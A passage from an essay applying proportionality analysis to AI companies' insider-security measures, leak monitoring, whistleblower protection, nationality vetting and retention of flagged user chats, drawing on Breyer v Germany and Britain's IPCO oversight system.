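At stage three, the broad package fails unless it catches thefts that the narrow one misses. For example, the broad package might record a message in which a receptionist agrees to let a stranger into the server room. The company can test this by hiring outsiders to try to steal a dummy file with the help of a few employees. In 2024, RAND recommended such simulated attacks, along with reducing how many people can access the weights.

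If the broad package catches a few more attempts than the narrow one, it goes on to stage four. The company would then find it hard to show that this extra protection justifies a serious interference with 2,000 people, 1,950 of whom cannot reach the weights. The narrow package passes easily because it places a moderate burden on 50 people to prevent a very serious loss.

### What the narrow package leaves uncovered

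The narrow package is much weaker against sabotage and leaks.

| Aim | What the narrow package covers | A further measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights | Most attempts by a single insider | A limit on how fast data can leave | Outside hackers, and two insiders working together |
| Preventing sabotage | Some direct changes to the stored weights | A second engineer approves changes to training code, data and safeguards | Harmful changes that look like honest mistakes |
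| Preventing leaks | Very little | Access only to the projects people work on, and software that stops marked files leaving | Whatever people remember and say |

If 400 people can change training code, examining their changes for sabotage would affect all of them. But they wrote that code for colleagues to use, so it is far less private than their messages. Keystroke logs would add little, because a deliberate error and an accidental one may involve the same typing.

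Leaks are harder to prevent because a valuable idea may fit into a short conversation, which keystroke logging does not capture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

Monitoring could help against employees who use company computers. The OpenAI engineer allegedly searched internal documents, and the former employee allegedly sent files to personal accounts. But a company can restrict and log access to sensitive documents without recording everybody's messages. AsiaOne's sources say anyone with access to OpenAI's main code store could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the main store does not contain the model weights. If engineers can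 see details of unrelated projects, the company should limit their access before it starts reading their messages.

### Whistleblowers

Monitoring for leaks can discourage employees from reporting dangers, a problem that monitoring for stolen weights mostly avoids. Software that can identify who told a reporter about a new product can also identify who told her that the company had ignored a dangerous test result, because it detects the contact but not the reason for it. Employees know this, so some who would have reported a danger will keep quiet.

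AsiaOne's article depended on people willing to take that risk. Five people familiar with the matter described years of internal warnings about OpenAI's security, some from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its programme is working. According to one source, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, months before the article appeared. Outsiders could hardly have assessed this dispute if nobody had talked, and leak monitoring that silenced these people would have hidden possible weaknesses in the security it was meant to protect.

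Suppose that each year ten employees would leak product plans and one other would reveal a hidden danger. If monitoring deters half of each group, the company prevents five leaks a year, and the public loses one warning every two years. One lost warning could matter more than all the product plans if it concerned a model that helps people make weapons.

This chilling effect belongs in two places in the assessment. Deterring an employee from speaking restricts her freedom of expression, which adds to the intrusion. Losing her warning makes the public less safe, which reduces the benefit the company can claim if its aim is safety. Nobody knows how large the effect is at AI companies, but an engineer who could lose her career has more to fear than someone reading about terrorism on Wikipedia.

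RAND's levels contain the same conflict. A company at level 2 protects staff who report security concerns. At level 4, it checks the content of communications and sets "canary traps", which are slightly different versions of a secret document that reveal whose copy leaked. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 promises to protect whistleblowers while running tools that are very good at identifying them.

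Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. An employee who published a training method to support a warning might help a hostile state, whatever her motives. A company can reasonably ask her to leave out such details and to try an internal channel or a regulator first. In 2025 California gave certain staff at frontier AI companies legal protection for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not cover telling journalists. Internal channels also work poorly when the complaint is about the people in charge.

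To reduce the harm to whistleblowers, a programme can log access to the most sensitive files instead of everyone's messages, and exclude contact with regulators and lawyers from any monitoring. Staff should be able to reach a reporting channel from a personal phone, because few people will trust a company's promise that it isn't monitoring its own computers. The company should also limit leak investigations to a published list of secrets, and any attempt to identify a source should need approval from someone independent of management. Some staff will still be afraid to speak, so logging everyone's messages to prevent leaks does even worse at stage four than logging them to protect the weights.

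### Consent at work

Staff contracts may include agreement to monitoring, which companies can cite in its support, but this agreement carries less weight than it would between equals. Barański and Mirosławski note that the European Court of Human Rights recognises employees' legal subordination to their employers, and that employees usually have less bargaining power. For the same reason, European data protection authorities are reluctant to accept consent as a legal basis for monitoring at work.

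Leading AI researchers are unusual because competitors would gladly hire many of them. But a researcher cannot leave so easily if her visa depends on her job or she would lose valuable shares. The office cleaners, whose messages the broad package might also record, are not in such demand. Moving also helps little if every leading company monitors its staff in the same way.

An employee's signature should therefore count as proof that they were told about the monitoring, not as a justification for it. Consent means more when people can refuse without losing much. If engineers can turn down access to the model weights without losing pay or prospects, those who accept it have made a real choice to work under closer logging.

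### Background checks and nationality

According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to. Verifying every new employee's identity is a fairly light measure that directly addresses this problem. Examining someone's debts, outside work and contacts with foreign officials is much more intrusive, so the company should reserve it for roles such as the 50. Vetting at hiring misses people who come under pressure later, another danger that Anthropic mentions.

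The hardest question is whether to treat staff differently because of their nationality. The security argument for doing so is serious, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives back home, and some governments have more power and more reason to do this than others. RAND's level 5 limits access to staff cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign nationals.

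A nationality rule is still a crude way to find spies. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 staff are foreign citizens and two of those 600 are spies. Excluding all 600 from sensitive work stops the two but penalises 598 innocent people. It also does nothing about disloyal citizens. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the spies Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, were American officials whom the government trusted with secrets.

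The rule might not have excluded the accused OpenAI engineer either. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lived in the United States for over a decade and become a permanent resident. A rule that admitted permanent residents would have let him in. A stricter rule would deprive the industry of many of its best people, since foreign nationals have long been central to it.

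American law generally forbids private employers from discriminating by national origin, and restricts citizenship requirements unless a law or government contract mandates them. The German ruling against police searches for Muslim students from certain countries supports a similar limit, because the court required specific facts and not just a general threat.

The milder alternative is to ask everyone who wants access to the weights about the same specific risks. An undisclosed job offer from a foreign royal is relevant whatever the engineer's nationality, and two-person approval works regardless of the thief's nationality too. If a company learns that a particular government is targeting its citizens abroad, it can warn the employees concerned and give them a confidential way to report threats against their families. They are more likely to report threats if the company has not already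 treated them as suspects.

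## Who should apply the test, and when a fixed rule is better

Suppose a safety team keeps flagged chats for 30 days and wants to keep them for a year. It works through the four stages in a written assessment and concludes that a year is proportionate. Every sentence in the assessment may be true, but the team that wanted the longer period also chose which alternatives to consider, rated the intrusion and decided the result.

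### What changes when a company reviews itself

In court, the government has to give its reasons for a measure, the person it has restricted can challenge them, and a judge with no stake in the measure decides. When a company reviews its own storage period, it gives its reasons only to itself. Users usually don't know that an assessment exists, so nobody argues on their behalf that 60 days might be enough.

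Judges often leave the original decision-maker some discretion, partly because legislators are elected and partly because officials know the subject better. Britain's Independent Surveillance Review made the second argument about spying, saying that judges are best at applying legal tests but ministers know more about the threat. A safety team can fairly say something similar, since it knows better than a lawyer how attackers spread a campaign over several weeks. That is a reason to trust the team's facts, once it has shown where they come from, but not its view of how much privacy users should give up for slightly better detection. If the reviewer belongs to the safety team, she is also giving any discretion she allows to herself and her colleagues.

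Petersen studied constitutional courts and credited judges' restraint largely to the institutions around them. In *The proportionality critique still stands* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), Sué González Hauck points out that these institutions can also correct a court's decisions. She warned international tribunals, which lack this support, against copying proportionality, and her warning applies at least as strongly to a company.

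### How judges shortened the test in Breyer

Even independent judges can depart from the procedure. Since 2004 German law has required telecoms companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who uses a prepaid SIM card. Patrick and Jonas Breyer objected, but in *Breyer v Germany* (2020) the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of their right to privacy. *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test* (De Hert and Bouchagiar, 2021) compares the court's reasoning with the full set of questions that European judges ask.

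| Question | What the court did in *Breyer* |
|---|---|
| Is the law clear, and does it protect against abuse? | Found it clear, and postponed the safeguards to the last stage |
| Is there a pressing social need? | Yes, fighting crime and terrorism |
| Does the storage help? | Yes, with wide discretion for the government |
| Did the government give relevant and sufficient reasons? | Skipped |
| Would something less intrusive work? | Skipped |
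| Is the storage proportionate to its aim? | Yes, because the interference was limited, and the law provided safeguards and later review |

The changes all helped the government. Moving the assessment of safeguards to the last stage let the judges ask whether people could complain after the authorities had used their data, although the Breyers objected to companies collecting it at all. Some of the safeguards the court relied on were in other statutes. The court also gave Germany more discretion because European countries disagreed about such storage. Only 15 of the 34 countries it surveyed required it, so the judges could equally have asked how the other 19 investigated crime without requiring it.

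The title of De Hert and Bouchagiar's paper says these changes are made "to achieve desired outcomes", but their evidence doesn't prove that motive. They call the loose test predictable, since the court usually asks fewer questions when it considers an interference minor, and very rarely asks about less intrusive means at all. A court could defend that as a sensible use of its time.

The reasoning is still circular, because the court graded the interference as limited and then skipped questions that might have changed the grade. Judge Ranzoni, who dissented, thought the real aim was a register of all mobile phone users, which is a much larger project than catching terrorists. The European judges had also counted the limits on access to the data as a safeguard, but four months after their judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down one of the provisions that gave authorities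 access, because it did not require a concrete danger or a suspicion of crime.

A company can avoid this by fixing the list of questions before anyone grades the measure. If the interference is light, short answers and modest evidence may be enough, but the company should still answer every question. Telling users they can appeal also doesn't explain why the company needs to store their chats.

### Signs of a rationalised assessment

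An assessment is rationalised when its authors had already decided and then looked for reasons. An outsider can rarely prove this, but four signs should make her suspicious:

- Alternatives invented to lose. The safety team compares a year's storage with deleting everything immediately and with keeping everything for ever, but not with 60 days. To prevent this, somebody who would prefer a milder measure should propose at least one of the alternatives.
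- An aim written after the measure. The team says it wants "to study patterns of misuse over twelve months", which only twelve months of storage can achieve. Earlier drafts and their dates often show which came first.
- Unexplained grades. The word "moderate" appears without any facts to support it. A second reviewer who sees the facts but not the grade should usually arrive at the same one.
- No measure ever refused. The company has completed 40 assessments in two years, and all 40 ended in approval.

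Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Engineers often build a tool before anyone writes down exactly what it is for, and a careful team drops its worst ideas before they reach a reviewer. So a company whose reviewers have not refused any proposals should be able to show which ones they changed.

### Outside authorisation in Britain

Britain has a system in which outsiders approve surveillance before it starts. As IPCO's *Authorisations* explains, police and intelligence agencies need two approvals to use the most intrusive powers, a requirement known as the double lock. A minister or senior officer first decides whether to issue a warrant. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve that decision before the agency may act.

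Under section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner reviews the first decider's conclusions about whether an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles a court would use in judicial review. If she refuses to approve the warrant, she must give written reasons, and the first decider can ask the head of IPCO, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide instead.

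These principles leave some doubt about how far a commissioner should challenge a minister's decision. IPCO (2018) published the guidance it had given its commissioners on how to approach these decisions. According to Computer Weekly, the guidance gave commissioners more room to challenge ministers' findings than many commentators had expected. A company should go further and have its outside reviewer decide necessity and balancing afresh, because a safety team lacks a minister's democratic mandate.

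Refusals are rare. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 in the year, eight of them among 3,036 applications to hack into phones, computers or other equipment. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* treats a similarly low number as a sign that applicants prepare carefully and commissioners are rigorous. But the number would also be low if commissioners approved almost anything.

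Better evidence comes from communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. IPCO's own staff decide most of these applications:

| Decision in 2024 | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 291,345 | 90.9% |
| Returned for rework | 29,129 | 9.1% |
| Rejected | 65 | 0.02% |

The reviewers rejected very few applications but sent back one in eleven, so the rejection rate alone understates how often they intervened. The most common reason for sending one back was that the applicant had not shown necessity. Necessity and proportionality together made up about 30% of the reasons, while many of the others were more technical, such as wrong dates. IPCO does not report how many of the returned applications were resubmitted with a narrower request, which would be the best measure of what the review achieves.

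Outside review can also be fairly cheap. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, which also pays for warrants and hundreds of inspections. Even if the whole budget went on communications data decisions, each would cost less than £50. OpenAI makes perhaps 800 referrals to the police a year. If an outside decision on each cost twenty times as much, the total would still be under £800,000.

### Where the British model is weak

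An outside reviewer depends on what the applicant tells her. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced the findings of an inquiry into MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, which had a policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents were. Someone at MI5 broke that policy when speaking to a BBC journalist, but MI5 twice wrongly assured IPCO that it had kept to the policy, and the courts were also given a false account. A company's reviewer should therefore be able to search the logs and talk to the engineers herself. IPCO is moving toward more direct access of this kind and carried out its first remote inspection of law enforcement records in early 2025.

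The applicant can also withhold documents or money. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the commissioner access to certain papers, and the commissioner received them only in September 2024. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets the budget of the commissioner's office and cut it by about 4% for 2025/26. A company that wants an independent reviewer should guarantee her funding for several years and let only the board dismiss her.

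Urgent cases are the third weakness. When there is no time to wait, for example because someone's life is in danger, an agency can act first and tell a commissioner afterwards. The commissioner can then stop the activity and order the agency to destroy what it collected. Nearly a fifth of the authorisations for hacking equipment in 2024 were urgent (565 of 3,028). All of them may have been justified, but that is a large share for a procedure meant to be an exception.

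An AI company would need the same exception for threats of imminent violence, where waiting a day for approval would be irresponsible. Later review is less useful in these cases, because the company can't undo a police visit the way it can delete a chat. But the reviewer can still tell staff they were wrong, and the company can correct its criteria before the next case.

### Safeguards inside the company

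Most companies will not send every measure to an outsider, so they also need internal safeguards. The simplest is to write down the reasons for a measure before deploying it. A reviewer can then compare what the team expected with what happened, and the team can't change its aim after seeing the results. This delays the launch, perhaps by a week for a serious measure. It also creates a record of doubts that a claimant's lawyer might use in court, so some company lawyers will advise staff not to write their doubts down. The company should overrule them, because an assessment that leaves out doubts is of little use.

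The company can also assign somebody to argue for the people affected. British courts do this in some secret hearings, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent people who cannot attend. In the storage example, the advocate would propose 60 days, ask for evidence about the other ten months, and point out that flagged chats include messages about users' relatives. She needs access to the same data as the safety team, since a special advocate in the Agent X litigation also received false answers. She may become a formality, or learn to object only mildly because the company pays her. A fixed term and the right to take her objections to the board help prevent this.

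Outsiders could look for the fourth sign if a company published the missing figures on referrals and the number of measures it refused, narrowed or returned. When the numbers are small, reasons are more useful than totals. Canada's intelligence commissioner reviewed only 14 ministerial authorisations in 2025, approving 13 fully and one in part, according to The Canadian Press (2026). He regards his decisions as a public record of how the agencies deal with the problems he raises. However, published details can help attackers avoid detection, and a company could inflate its count of refusals by submitting proposals it expects to be rejected.

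An expiry date makes a measure stop unless somebody renews it. Renewal can easily become a formality, so the reviewer should look at how the measure has worked. When an undercover police operation lasts a year, IPCO inspects it before a commissioner decides whether to renew it. A company might set an expiry period of a year for moderate interferences and six months for serious ones. The main risk is that a useful safeguard lapses because someone forgot the date. An automatic warning a month earlier should prevent this.

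Changes such as a new model, a new use for stored chats, or a doubling in the number of false flags should trigger a new assessment before the expiry date. Changes to settings are easy to overlook. If an engineer lowers a classifier's threshold, staff may soon be reading three times as many chats under the old assessment. The assessment aid by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel includes questions about who may change such settings and when. Requiring a new assessment may lead engineers to put off useful improvements to avoid the paperwork, so the company should base the trigger on a change's effect, such as a 20% rise in the number of chats staff open.

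### The case for fixed rules

All these safeguards are meant to improve the weighing. Another approach is to take the decision away from the people who would weigh and give them a rule, such as "staff may not open a chat that the classifier has not flagged".

In his 1991 book *Playing by the Rules*, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained that a rule generalises from a purpose, so following it will sometimes produce a result that doesn't serve that purpose. Somebody who follows it only when the result is right isn't really following a rule. The reason to follow it anyway is that people who decide each case on its merits also make mistakes.

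Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers free to depart from it could correct all 50. If they misjudged 80 of the 1,000, though, the company would make fewer mistakes with the rule. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equal, and one of the rule's 50 might involve a planned shooting.

Rules also let users predict what will happen to their chats, and staff can apply them in seconds. Urbina thinks proportionality loses this predictability when it makes room for moral argument, according to *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, a review of his book. In *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship*, Webber (2010) argues that the language of weights and costs hides more about the reasoning than it reveals.

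Rules are most valuable in an emergency. The morning after a chatbot user has killed several people, an executive under pressure from a minister might propose searching everyone's chats for people who admired the killer. The aim would seem as important as it could be, privacy would seem trivial, and no reviewer would want to be the one who said no. A ban on opening unflagged chats does not depend on how anyone grades privacy that morning. The company could still abandon the ban, but it would have to do so openly if it had published it.

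### The case for weighing

Rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee. Suppose a company deletes all flagged chats after 30 days, without exception. It bans a user on day 2, she appeals on day 25, and on day 30 the software deletes the only evidence that she was writing a novel. The rule was meant to protect her, but a reviewer who could weigh the facts would have kept the chat for another week.

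Rules may also be less predictable than they look. Johann Ruben Leiss, replying to González Hauck in Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an integrated, predictable and coherent international legal system* (2015), argues that people who interpret rules usually weigh interests too, but less openly. OpenAI's referral policy supports his argument, because an employee deciding whether a vague plan for next month is "imminent" is probably weighing the danger against the intrusion, and the rule doesn't require her to record this. Leiss is less convincing about rules with observable conditions, such as whether 30 days have passed, because checking them requires no weighing.

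*Whatever Works* (Kyritsis 2014) defends proportionality on pragmatic grounds. Kyritsis is sympathetic to the critics' view of rights, but thinks courts can still use the test if it leads to better respect for rights overall, given what judges know and their place among other institutions. He presents this as a hypothesis that needs evidence. A company should treat the choice between the test and a fixed rule the same way, because the answer may differ from one decision to the next. It could take 200 old cases whose outcomes it knows, apply a proposed rule to all of them, have reviewers weigh the same cases without seeing the outcomes, and compare the serious mistakes under each method.

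### Using the test to write the rules

A company can use the test's four stages to write rules when it has time and can hear from an advocate and an outside reviewer. Staff can then follow those rules without weighing each case again. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly required lawmakers to provide a definitive list of the serious offences for which telecoms records could be used.

For flagged chats, the rules might be:

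- Software deletes each flagged chat after 30 days, unless the user has appealed or a court has ordered the company to keep it.
- A reviewer first sees an extract without the account name, and opens the whole chat only if the extract describes a method, a target or a date for an attack.
- Nobody searches unflagged chats.
- A case that the rules clearly did not foresee goes to two senior employees from different teams, who decide within a day and send their reasons to the outside reviewer.

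The last rule leaves some room for weighing, so staff could use it to bypass the others. The company should therefore count the exceptions. If 1 case in 100 goes to the senior employees, the rules probably fit well. If it is 1 in 5, either the rules are bad or staff have learned to avoid them, and the company should run the four stages again. Exceptions that increase intrusion should be harder to get than exceptions that reduce it, because the company has to justify intrusion. Staff should record both kinds, since a decision not to open a chat can also be a serious mistake.

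Fixed rules suit decisions that staff make often, quickly and under pressure, such as whether to open a flagged chat. They also suit decisions where one person's mistake could be irreversible, such as copying model weights. Weighing each case suits rare decisions that involve unfamiliar facts, such as whether to hide a camera after somebody has found a recorder in a meeting room.

Emergencies need their own rules, written in advance. A company could allow a wider search for 72 hours after an attack, limited to accounts with a documented link to the attacker. The search would end automatically unless the outside reviewer extended it, so the executives who ordered it could not extend it themselves.
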